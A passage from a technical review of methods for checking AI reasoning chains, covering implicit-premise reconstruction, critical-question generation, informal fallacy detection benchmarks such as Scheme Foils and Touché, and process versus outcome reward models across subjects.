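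Language models can write missing premises as well as choose between them. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, used 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts. The first statement supported the second in a third of the pairs, attacked it in another third, and was unrelated to it in the rest. For the supporting and attacking pairs, DeepSeek v3.2 wrote either one linking premise or a series of them. A program translated all the statements into logic, treated sufficiently similar phrases as equivalent, and used a solver to decide whether the first statement entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither.

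Accuracy was 43% without added premises, 51% with one and 56% with four, compared with 33% for guessing. The premises evidently help the solver, but this doesn't show that the method can recognise a bad step, because the prompt labelled each pair as support or attack. If the prompt said that P1 and P2 support S3, DeepSeek would presumably write a premise that makes them do so. It also wrote no premises for the unrelated pairs. A real detector wouldn't have these labels, so it would have to try to link unrelated pairs too, and might sometimes succeed.

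In an earlier paper, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the same researchers had the model write helpful and unhelpful premises for the same argument. The helpful ones were meant to make the claim follow, and the unhelpful ones to contradict it or leave it unsupported. The fact that a language model can write a premise that completes an argument is therefore no evidence that the argument is good.

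Longer explanations add more claims to check. One pair in Feng and Hunter's data links "landfills produce a lot of odour" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash". The shorter explanation adds one premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is easy to accept. The longer one goes from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management. Several of these links are doubtful, although longer series of premises improved the solver's accuracy overall.

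Good examples for training and testing are also hard to find. *Mind the Gap* (2023) creates gaps by deleting sentences from essays by language learners, so the missing text is known. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, object that this doesn't produce natural enthymemes. The writer thought the deleted sentences were worth stating, whereas real unstated premises are ones the writer took for granted, overlooked or preferred not to mention.

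### How charitable to be

As Blair pointed out, a checker can make any step valid by adding a conditional from the step's premises to its conclusion. But a checker that adds no premises, like VeriCoT with premise generation turned off, rejects almost every chain.

Pastor and Oostdijk require a reconstructed argument to be valid, but only to make sure that it leaves nothing out. Other rules decide which premises are allowed:

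- The completed argument must follow a recognisable argumentation scheme.
- At least two premises must share a term.
- At least two parts of the argument must be explicit in the text.
- The annotator may add only one proposition, apart from any commonsense premises the argument needs.
- A conditional that merely restates the inference doesn't count.

The researchers applied these rules to 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. In an example from their guidelines, someone doesn't want the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies one day. The rules lead to the general claim "vaccines cause infertility", which a reader can check and find to be false, rather than the trivial conditional "if I want babies, I don't want the vaccine".

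Even with these rules, people often disagree. At least three annotators judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52. Agreement among the three people who helped develop the guidelines rose from almost zero to 0.45 as the rules became stricter, then fell to 0.31 in the last round, partly because one annotator's work was inconsistent. The main annotators were expected to label only about seven or eight tweets an hour, and found that their work got worse after two hours. Pastor and Oostdijk think that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people read a tweet. In preliminary tests, models trained on the full range of annotators' labels could outperform models trained only on the majority label.

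These rules are meant to recover what the writer had in mind, including bad reasoning. A detector needs to know something slightly different, which is whether *any* acceptable premise would make the step good enough. It could look for the weakest premise that brings the step up to the standard it claims, discard it if it only restates the step, and then check it against the source and common knowledge. In the clinic chain, this would give:

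| Step | Weakest premise that would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S2: The clinic earned the bonus | The clinic belongs to the network | Accept if the setting makes it clear; otherwise check |
| S3: The reminders caused the whole fall | Nothing else contributed to the fall | Flag |
| "The reminders probably helped" | Reminders usually reduce missed appointments | Accept if there is good evidence for it |

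Choosing the weakest premise also protects the writer from a straw man. S2 doesn't depend on every clinic in the country belonging to the network, so a checker that added this premise would flag S2 for a claim the writer doesn't need. But there may be no single weakest premise, and the checker still has to judge whether the one it finds is acceptable. The procedure lets a reader see that judgement but doesn't make it more reliable.

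### Asking a question instead

A checker can output a critical question instead of attributing a premise to the writer. For S3, the question could be whether anything else changed between February and April.

In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 contributions to real debates and almost 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments. Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.54. Eleven language models wrote three questions about each of 34 test texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57% of its questions rated useful, averaged across three automatic measures. The true figure may be a little higher, because the measures counted a question as not useful if it didn't match any question people had already labelled.

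About half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two stock templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker gives for a claim. That question can apply to almost any step, so it doesn't help distinguish S3 from S1.

Language models were also poor at judging whether questions were useful. When they had only the annotation guidelines, their agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Matching new questions to ones that people had already labelled worked much better, with a kappa of up to 0.57, but a new reasoning chain won't have labelled questions. Even so, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes several questions and a second chooses the three most useful. The system won a competition on the same task, but this doesn't show how much the second model contributed. Choosing the best of several questions may also be easier than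 deciding whether one question is useful.

Critical questions can be asked about sound steps too, so a critic has to look for the answer in the source before judging a step. A premise that opening hours, staffing and illness rates all stayed the same would partly answer the question about S3, but P1 to P3 don't answer it even in part.

### Applying this to reasoning chains

With argument mining, a detector could name the premise missing from each step instead of marking both S2 and S3 "unsupported". S2 is missing the premise that the clinic is in the network, and S3 is missing the premise that nothing else contributed to the fall. A reader could then settle the first premise by looking up the clinic, and would know what evidence to ask for on the second.

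None of these experiments used chains written by language models, so it isn't clear how well the methods would transfer. A sufficiency classifier trained on essays labels a whole paragraph at once, but a chain may have dozens of steps that each need a label. The cues it learned from essays may not transfer either, since models seldom support claims with personal anecdotes. People who write tweets and debate posts also leave out premises for reasons that may not apply to a model, such as knowing what their readers already believe or not wanting to defend a weak point.

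Adding premises is also riskier in a chain than in a single argument, because later steps can use them. If a checker accepts "nothing else contributed to the fall" to repair S3, then S4 passes as well. The checker therefore has to record which steps depend on premises it added, so that rejecting one of those premises also reopens every step built on it.

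## Detecting informal fallacies

Fallacy detectors look for named kinds of bad argument. This avoids a lot of work, because no one has to find and judge the missing premise of every step. A detector takes a passage and outputs the name of a fallacy or "none". For a passage containing P1, P2 and S3, a good answer would be "false cause", or "post hoc" if the detector's list of labels includes it.

Informal fallacies depend on an argument's content and context, not just on its logical form. The participant guidelines of Touché (2026), which runs competitions in argument analysis, define a fallacy as an argument that seems convincing at first glance but is flawed. The flaw can be a premise that people don't generally accept or an inference that is too weak. A fallacy is therefore not always a non sequitur. For example, many lists of fallacies include circular reasoning, even though its conclusion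 follows from its premises.

Detection means deciding whether a passage contains a fallacy, and classification means naming the fallacy. A detector that called S3 a hasty generalisation would be correct that it contains a fallacy but wrong about which one. Detection matters far more to someone looking for non sequiturs, but many published scores measure only classification.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

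Many fallacies are misuses of argumentation schemes, which are patterns of reasoning that are usually fine. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty schemes, each with its own critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, the arguer concludes that something is probably true because an expert says it is. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) lists the critical questions for this scheme: is the person a genuine expert, in the relevant field, speaking within their competence?

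In their example, an argument about the climate that cites a named climatologist passes these questions, so it is a sound appeal to expert opinion. The same argument citing a talk-show host fails the first question, so it is the fallacy of appeal to authority. The two arguments might differ only in the name, so a detector needs information about the person cited.

S3 follows a scheme for inferring a cause from a correlation or a sequence of events, and it fails the critical question of whether something else could explain the change.

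*The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay for general readers in Persuasion, argues against having a list of fallacies because good and bad instances are so similar. It claims that hardly anyone commits a fallacy defined strictly enough to make every instance invalid, while a definition loose enough to fit real arguments also fits many good ones. In the case of post hoc, few people believe that whatever comes first *must* cause what comes next. If the fallacy instead means inferring a cause from a sequence without enough other evidence, a detector has to judge how much evidence is enough, which it would have to do even without the label. The label is still useful because it indicates which evidence to look for.

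### The main datasets

LOGIC, a dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2022, has 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, taken from educational websites. In one, someone passes their exams every time they wear a certain necklace and concludes that the necklace is the cause. None of the examples is labelled sound, so LOGIC can't be used to measure how often a detector mistakes sound reasoning for a fallacy.

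CoCoLoFa (2024) contains 7,706 comments that crowd workers wrote on news articles with help from a language model. The labels are appeals to authority, the majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, plus false dilemma, hasty generalisation, slippery slope and "none". There is no label for false cause, so a detector trained on CoCoLoFa cannot label S3 as one.

Helwe, Calamai and colleagues merged several earlier datasets under one taxonomy in *MAFALDA*. They annotated part of the result by hand, explaining each label, and designed a scoring method that allows for the task's subjectivity.

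Labeling informal fallacies involves considerable subjective judgment. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes a dataset in which two experts marked more than 11,000 spans in Italian social media posts with 20 fallacy types. The experts discussed their labels over several rounds to remove mistakes but kept their real disagreements. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a later competition that used the same dataset and treated both experts' labels as equally valid.

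### Naming the fallacy

Language models can name fallacies more accurately when they have a description of what each one looks like in practice. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) extracted these descriptions from LOGIC's training examples. Llama 3.3 70B first explained why each example was fallacious. OpenAI's o4-mini then replaced the topic words with placeholders and produced about three to six patterns for each type of fallacy. One pattern for false cause is, roughly, presenting a correlation as proof of causation while ignoring other explanations.

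The table gives the percentage of 299 test examples that two models labelled correctly:

| What the prompt contained | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the fallacies | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Logical forms from a reference website | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| The most similar training example of each type | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| Extracted patterns | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Patterns, similar examples and explanations | 74.2 | 73.1 |

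With so few examples, the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. Patterns taken from one dataset also did not always help on another. With patterns from LOGIC, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.7% on Reddit comments but fell from 67.3% to 65.5% on American presidential debates.

Some mistakes happen because one argument can fit several fallacy labels. In an example from LOGIC, a teaching assistant suggests giving a few extra points to students who completed a hard assignment. The professor objects that students won't work hard if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason. This objection exaggerates the proposal, and its label in LOGIC is "extension fallacy". In a version of the test where models first wrote out the argument's structure, o4-mini chose that label, while three other models chose hasty generalisation, false cause and deductive fallacy.

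Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, used a much longer list, with 232 fallacies and one test statement for each. They turned each fallacy's description into a series of yes-or-no questions and told the model to find a fallacy for which all the answers matched. In another version, the model also received a graph of fallacies that are easily confused, and had to check the related ones before deciding. These are the percentages of correct labels:

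| What the prompt contained | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Questions and graph | 62.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The questions alone helped only Claude. The figures in the last row are probably too high, because the researchers built the graph from the models' mistakes in the first test and then used the same 232 statements again.

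"Non sequitur" is one of the 232 labels. It overlaps with several others and was among the labels Claude most often assigned incorrectly.

### Telling fallacies from sound arguments

Classifiers that do well on a standard test can wrongly flag many sound arguments elsewhere. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) trained a classifier on the CoCoLoFa dataset that reached an F1 of 86% on that dataset's test set. On a new set of 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, it flagged 64% of the 150 sound ones as fallacies. Singh had deliberately chosen many sound arguments with phrases common in fallacies, such as "experts say". One was that several studies have shown that exercise is good for the heart, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often".

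To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, one sound and one fallacious, on the same topic and in similar words. In one pair, both arguments start with a man who hasn't eaten in 12 hours. The conclusion is that he is probably hungry in the sound argument, and that he must be a terrible guitar player in the fallacious one. Adding these pairs to the training data cut false alarms from 64% to 26.7% and raised the share of fallacies caught from 84% to 95%. These figures come from a single training run and a test set that Singh assembled and lightly reworded.

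A small change in wording greatly changed how often a prompted model mistook sound arguments for fallacies. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 19% of the sound arguments when asked to classify each argument as valid or a fallacy, and 74% when asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" It caught nearly all the fallacies with either prompt.

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* used Reddit comments, and its organisers made the sound arguments harder to distinguish from the fallacies by choosing ones that each resembled a particular fallacy. A legitimate appeal to authority, for example, resembles a fallacious one. According to Touché's official results, the best system had an average F1 of 0.81 over the two classes. It detected 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments.

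Fallacious and sound arguments were about equally common in that test. If only one step in ten of a reasoning chain were faulty, the same rates would produce about 78 correct flags and 152 false alarms per 1,000 steps, so only about a third of the flags would be right.

Touché also provided an "enhanced" version of each comment, which Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten with knowledge of the labels. In one original comment, someone dismisses all Hondas because a friend's car died and their own had transmission trouble. The enhanced version adds "That's all the proof anyone needs" and the claim that every Honda ever made is the same. The best F1 on enhanced text was 0.96, but a simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.88, which suggests that the rewriting added words that reveal the label. Scores on the original comments are a much better guide to a detector's performance on new text.

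Political debates have proved harder still. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on US presidential debates, with 18,925 passages for detection. The best F1 from text alone was 0.34 for detecting a fallacy and 0.49 for identifying which of six types it was.

### Scheme Foils: sound arguments on the same scheme

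Singh and colleagues argue that these false alarms occur because detectors learn to recognise which scheme an argument uses, not whether it uses the scheme well. Such a detector can still do well on a standard test because the test's "none" class contains hardly any good arguments that share a scheme with one of the fallacies.

In one study, two annotators examined 183 items labeled "none" (no fallacy) from four datasets, including CoCoLoFa and MAFALDA. Only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as a listed fallacy. The rest were other kinds of arguments or not arguments at all. On such a test, a detector that flags every appeal to authority would produce almost no false positives.

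#### How they built the arguments

For each fallacious comment, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments on the same topic, in a similar style and at a similar length:

- A matched argument uses the same scheme and reaches the same conclusion, but answers the critical question. If the original cites a talk-show host on the climate, the matched argument might cite a climatologist.
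- A control argument uses a different scheme, such as a generalisation from a large and representative sample.

A different model, DeepSeek, then discarded arguments that didn't fit their instructions. This left 655 matched arguments and 738 controls based on CoCoLoFa. The researchers released them, with a similar set based on Reddit comments, as Scheme Foils.

The controls are meant to rule out the possibility that a classifier might flag matched arguments just because they are machine-written or polished. Neither trait should lead it to pick the original fallacy's name. If it labels a matched argument "appeal to authority" much more often than a control written from the same comment, it must be responding to the scheme.

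#### What the classifier did

The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model trained on CoCoLoFa five times with different random seeds. On average, it flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" items and 58.9% of the matched arguments. It gave matched arguments the original fallacy's name 40.9 percentage points more often than it did controls. It labelled 85.9% of the controls with the scheme they used and only 0.4% with the original fallacy's name.

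The result doesn't seem to come from testing a classifier on unfamiliar text. When the researchers trained on Reddit comments and tested on arguments based on Reddit comments, the rates were 5.7% for the "none" class and 62.0% for matched arguments. The effect was weaker for appeal to nature and false dilemma than for the other six types.

Singh and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that their explanation is right. A pure scheme recogniser would have flagged nearly all the matched arguments, but this one passed about 41% of them.

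The classifier flagged 93.5% of the controls, far more than the matched arguments. Some controls were bad arguments, but not enough to explain this. Singh and colleagues write that the two sets differ only in scheme, but the prompts for the two sets also differed. The prompt for controls told Gemini to check that a reader would recognise the new scheme, while the prompt for matched arguments had no such check and required the original conclusion. This may have made the schemes in the controls unusually obvious and raised the 85.9% figure, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier flagged so many matched arguments.

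#### Prompted language models

The researchers gave the same arguments to three language models, without letting them reason first. The second and third columns show how often each detector flagged CoCoLoFa's "none" items and the matched arguments when it had to name a fallacy or answer "none". The fourth shows how much more often it gave the original fallacy's name to matched arguments than to controls. The last shows the difference between the flag rates for matched arguments and "none" items under a yes-or-no prompt. Differences are in percentage points.

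| Detector | "None" items | Matched | Original name: matched minus controls | Yes-or-no prompt: matched minus "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | +40.9 | not applicable |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +45.6 | −33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +31.0 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +25.5 | −25.6 |

All three models tended to label arguments by their scheme, but their extra false alarms on matched arguments were much less stable. Qwen had practically none, and when asked "Does the following argument commit a logical fallacy?", all three models flagged matched arguments *less* often than ordinary "none" items.

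Singh and colleagues suggest that having to name a fallacy type makes a model pass many ordinary comments, because those comments don't fit any scheme on the list. The yes-or-no question also covers fallacies outside the eight types, so some of the ordinary comments that models flag may in fact be fallacious. The yes-or-no result is more relevant to someone who only wants to know whether a step is faulty, and it gives no evidence that sound arguments are harder for these models when they share a scheme with a fallacy.

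#### Checks by people and on existing text

Three volunteers who didn't know the classifier's labels judged 72 matched arguments and found 67 valid. ModernBERT flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 valid arguments based on CoCoLoFa, so invalid arguments in the set explain very little of the false-alarm rate. A separate group judged 40 controls and found 77.5% valid.

The researchers also searched the existing datasets for human-written sound arguments that follow a fallacy's scheme, but found only 13. The classifier flagged 7 of these, compared with 21 of 110 sound arguments that follow other schemes. This difference fits their explanation, but with so few examples, the true rate for the first group could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%.

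In Touché's larger set of sound arguments, the classifier flagged 26.2%, compared with 16.3% of ordinary "none" comments from Reddit and 42.9% of matched arguments based on Reddit. It named the fallacy that a flagged Touché argument resembled only 15.1% of the time, while guessing among eight types would give 12.5%. The strong link between scheme and label in the constructed arguments is therefore almost absent here, possibly because resembling a fallacy is a looser relation than sharing its scheme and answering its critical question.

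Singh and colleagues caution that the 58.9% figure depends on how Gemini wrote the arguments, so it is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in actual use. They also note that their human checks were small and that the work covers only eight fallacy types. They haven't tested whether adding matched arguments to the training data would help. Singh's earlier pairs suggest it might, although Singh didn't build them around schemes.

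### A sound counterpart to S3

False cause is not one of the eight types, so Scheme Foils doesn't test arguments like S3. The same design would work, though. Three passages about the reminders could be:

- Fallacious: "The clinic began sending reminders on 1 March. Missed appointments fell by 20% between February and April. The reminders caused the whole fall."
- Matched: "The network chose 20,000 of its 40,000 patients at random and sent them reminders from 1 March. Their missed appointments fell by 20% between February and April, while the other patients' stayed level. The reminders caused the whole fall."
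- Control: "A statistician who has studied attendance across the network for years says that the reminders caused the fall. They probably did."

A scheme recogniser would label the first two arguments "false cause" and the third "appeal to authority", but a good detector would flag only the first. In the second, the patients without reminders show what would have happened anyway, which answers the critical question. Illness, opening hours and bad months should affect both groups about equally, because patients were assigned at random.

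The size of the trial also matters. Suppose a single clinic ran it, and each group missed 100 appointments in February. If one group then missed 80 in April and the other missed 100, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the reminders had no effect. A detector that accepted any argument mentioning a randomised trial would be relying on another surface cue.

Singh's training pairs include causal arguments, but with a different distinction between sound and fallacious ones. In the sound version of one argument, a plant died because it got no sunlight for two weeks, and in the fallacious version, it died shortly after someone played rock music, "so the music must have killed it". The first is sound because it gives a known mechanism. Reminders also have a plausible mechanism, since patients forget appointments, but that doesn't show that they caused the *whole*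 fall. A classifier trained on these pairs might therefore accept S3 if the chain also mentioned forgetful patients. Singh's improved classifier still sometimes missed post hoc arguments, among other fallacies.

### Resisting a fallacious argument

A language model may be able to name a fallacy and still be persuaded by one. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measure this with LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments of ten types. The test has three stages:

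1. The model must answer the question correctly.
2. The model sees a false claim with no argument for it, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model sees up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each.

The score after k arguments is

LFR@k = (cases in which the model has still not given the wrong answer) / (cases that reached stage 3)

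On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 withstood 95% of false-cause arguments after three rounds, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B withstood 48%. GPT-4 withstood 80% of false-cause arguments but only 39% of appeals to authority. Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family did better on average. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more resistant.

These scores don't measure detection. A model can keep its answer because it is sure of the fact, without noticing anything wrong with the argument. The arguments also mix true facts with invented ones, so a model may change its answer partly because it believes an invented expert, which is a mistake about the premises rather than the inference. The results are still relevant to critics, since a critic has to read a chain's argument before judging it and could be persuaded in the same way.

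### Fallacy names and reasoning written by models

Many mistakes in model-written reasoning, such as a wrong subtraction or a rule applied to the wrong person, have no fallacy name. Two of the four types of inference error in Pham and colleagues' benchmark have close traditional counterparts. Reversed Reasoning resembles the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent (concluding p from "if p then q" and q), and Overreaching Claim includes hasty generalisation as well as S3. The other two, Wrong Argument Reading and Rule Violation, are mostly failures to follow the text.

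Many informal fallacies arise in disputes between people. A model's reasoning chain for a tax question is unlikely to include an attack on an opponent's character or an appeal to pity. A detector trained on Reddit comments may therefore have learned mostly to detect faults that reasoning chains rarely contain.

No published study appears to have run an informal-fallacy detector on ordinary chains of thought and compared its flags with human labels. Wang and colleagues say that language models frequently produce fallacies in their own reasoning, but they tested their method on example statements from a fallacy dataset. Shen and colleagues used arguments written by language models, but those models were told to write fallacies. ForEx checks models' explanations of fallacies in statements about the climate, not the models' own arguments.

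S3 by itself is a bare claim, so a detector would also need P1 and P2 as input to identify the inference from sequence to cause. It would need another method to track propagated errors such as S4.

The closest evidence concerns formal reasoning. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 383 logic problems to 38 models and checked whether the models' wrong answers were ones people tend to give. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat a premise as raising a question and hastily accept whatever seems to answer it. Suppose a clinic either sent reminders and extended its hours, or hired staff and moved building. Told that it sent reminders, many people would conclude that it extended its hours. But it could have hired staff, moved building and sent reminders without extending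 its hours.

More capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes matched the theory's predictions. That share correlated modestly (0.36) with a public ranking of the models. Reversing the order of the premises made many models commit fewer of these fallacies, as it does with people. Since Richardson and colleagues classified only the models' answers, their results don't show how often a fallacious step appears in a reasoning chain or whether a detector would find it.

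## How far step checking carries over from mathematics to other subjects

Developers have trained and tested most step checkers on mathematics. Some researchers test them on legal arguments or diagnoses by measuring whether the checkers' scores help to pick better final answers. This evidence is indirect, because a checker can give good answers higher scores without locating the fault in a bad chain. Direct evidence is scarcer and comes from comparing a checker's flags with steps that people have marked as faulty.

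### Picking answers with step scores

Suppose a model writes five chains about whether the reminders caused the whole fall in missed appointments. A PRM scores the steps, and each chain gets the score of its worst step:

| Answer | Chain scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| They caused the whole fall | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The evidence doesn't settle it | 0.7, 0.9 | 1.6 |

Majority voting ignores the scores and picks "they caused the whole fall", three to two. Weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and picks the other answer. Best-of-N takes the answer of the highest-scoring chain, which here is the same as weighted voting's. But best-of-N is more fragile. If the PRM wrongly gave the first chain 0.95, best-of-N would switch to the wrong answer, while weighted voting would still pick the right one, by 1.60 to 1.55.

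A PRM that gave every chain the same score would leave the majority vote unchanged. The gain over majority voting therefore roughly measures how much useful information the scores contain.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured this gain in 14 subjects, with about 150 questions in each from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and the votes were among 16 of them. These are some of the results, with gains in percentage points:

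| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with a mathematics PRM | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.20 | +1.47 |

The mathematics PRM is a Qwen2.5-Math model trained on PRM800K's human labels. It helps in mathematics, less in physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, and barely at all in other subjects. In law, a gain of 0.35 points amounts to half a question out of 145.

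### Training on many subjects

VersaPRM is a mathematics PRM with further training on all 14 subjects. Zeng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B to look for the first bad step in each solution. This gave 84,098 labelled chains. In law, the resulting gain of 7.93 points corresponds to 11 or 12 questions.

To test whether VersaPRM had learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions, the researchers trained one PRM on the mathematics part of the data and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too, so the variety of subjects seems to matter.

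The labels are rough. For each of 30 questions, the researchers checked by hand one chain that the labelling model had passed and two that it had faulted. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the faults. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on the passed chains fell to 7%, presumably because the model then faulted nearly all of them. They removed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

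The labelling prompt also told the model to fault any step that contradicts the reference answer. This biases the labels towards the outcome, as Rahman and colleagues also found when they gave a labelling model the answer. VersaPRM could therefore improve votes in law by learning what right answers tend to look like, without learning which legal inferences fail, and a voting test can't distinguish between these two skills.

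Zeng and colleagues also had a model rewrite good steps to create extra training errors. One of their five error types was "non-sequitur", which they defined as information irrelevant to the question. S3 would not count under that definition, because the timing of the reminders is relevant to what caused the fall. Training on the 73,829 altered steps did not significantly improve the PRM.

### Judging steps or judging answers

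If step labels are this unreliable outside mathematics, an outcome reward model (ORM) might do as well as a process reward model (PRM). In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ORMs and PRMs from the same base models and compared them on the same 14 subjects. They built two versions of each, a generative one and one that returns a score at once.

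The results in mathematics were familiar. Among models that score immediately, PRMs beat ORMs, and the generative versions did better still. Across the 14 subjects, with solutions from five models, the PRM and ORM that score immediately performed about equally well. The generative PRM was the weakest of the four, and the generative ORM was the most robust. It also did best on graduate-level science questions, and was best or roughly tied for best on medical and legal exams.

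This result may reflect the quality of the labels more than the value of judging steps. The ORMs learned from accurate labels, because a program can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key, but the PRMs learned from Zeng and colleagues' machine labels, about a quarter of which are probably wrong. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the PRM that scores directly performed much worse.

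Success was also measured by the final answer. In 15.3% of ProcessBench's chains, at least one step is faulty but the answer is right. PRMs scored especially badly on these chains because they tended to reject them, and larger PRMs scored worse than smaller ones. Someone looking for non sequiturs, though, would want those chains flagged.

The ORMs use the reasoning, since they became much less accurate when the researchers replaced a chain's intermediate steps with steps from other chains. But an ORM doesn't identify which step to distrust. The generative ORM also took over 100 times as long per chain as the models that score a chain directly.

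Lee and colleagues attribute the generative PRM's poor results to a filter on its training data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. Long chains with noisy labels seldom pass this filter, so it removed many of them. Gains tended to be smaller in subjects where the filter distorted the range of chain lengths more (correlation −0.625). They then relaxed the filter and had Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the labels. More chains passed, but the lengths stayed distorted and performance didn't improve, so the explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

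### How false alarms add up

Long chains cause a more basic problem for any checker that judges steps separately. If it wrongly flags a sound step with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a sound chain of T steps with probability

(1 − a)^T

With a false-alarm rate of a = 0.02 per step, the checker passes 0.98¹⁰ = 82% of sound ten-step chains and 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of sound fifty-step chains. To pass 82% of sound fifty-step chains, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per step. An ORM makes a single judgement per chain, so false alarms don't compound across steps, though a longer chain may still be harder to judge.

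The effect is weaker if false alarms cluster in the same chains or if a critic raises fewer per step when it reads a whole chain at once, as o4-mini did in C²-Faith.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a PRM's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the chain's score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a constant. If the chain's score is the product of its step scores, for example, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add up. The result for PRMs assumes that the average error per step doesn't shrink in longer chains and that errors on nearby steps aren't too strongly correlated. The constant bound for ORMs follows largely from the assumption that the variance of their errors is limited.

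The experiments partly support the theory. As chains grew longer, the PRMs' accuracy in predicting right answers fell considerably compared with the ORMs'. Across the 14 subjects, average chain length correlated at −0.608 with the generative PRM's gain over majority voting. For the non-generative PRM, the correlation was −0.058, which is close to zero.

### LSR-Ben: locating the faulty step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, provide the broadest direct test. Their benchmark has 3,595 chains by 15 language models, with about 400 chains in each of nine subjects, roughly half of them faulty. The four sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science) use MMLU-Pro questions. The other five subjects are types of logical reasoning:

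- Deductive: problems that first-order logic can solve without outside knowledge.
- Inductive: working out a rule from examples of how it changes lists of numbers.
- Abductive: finding the deepest cause that would explain an observation.
- Analogical: choosing which of four stories most resembles a given one.
- Mixed: exam-style questions that may need several types of reasoning.

As in ProcessBench, a language model first divided the solutions into more even steps. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees then looked for the first faulty step in each chain. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their answers, for up to two rounds. The researchers kept a chain only if at least two annotators agreed in the end. They also dropped chains with wrong answers in which the annotators had found no fault. In all, they discarded about 15% of the chains. All three annotators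 agreed on 76.4% of the rest, but this was after discussion, so the figure overstates how often people would agree independently.

The annotators also recorded the type of each error. A "logical error" is a conclusion that can't be derived or inferred from the available information, which is close to the definition of a non sequitur. Logical errors made up 65% of all errors, with a range of 26% to 44% in the sciences and 81% to 95% in the logical subjects. LSR-Ben is therefore a better test of non sequitur detection than ProcessBench, whose labels don't separate non sequiturs from arithmetic mistakes.

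The scores below are first-error F1, multiplied by 100. Gemini-3.8-flash is a general model with a prompt, and its extended reasoning was switched off:

| Subject | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | VersaPRM | Gemini-3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (ProcessBench) | 78.3 | 51.5 | 83.4 |
| Physics | 48.7 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
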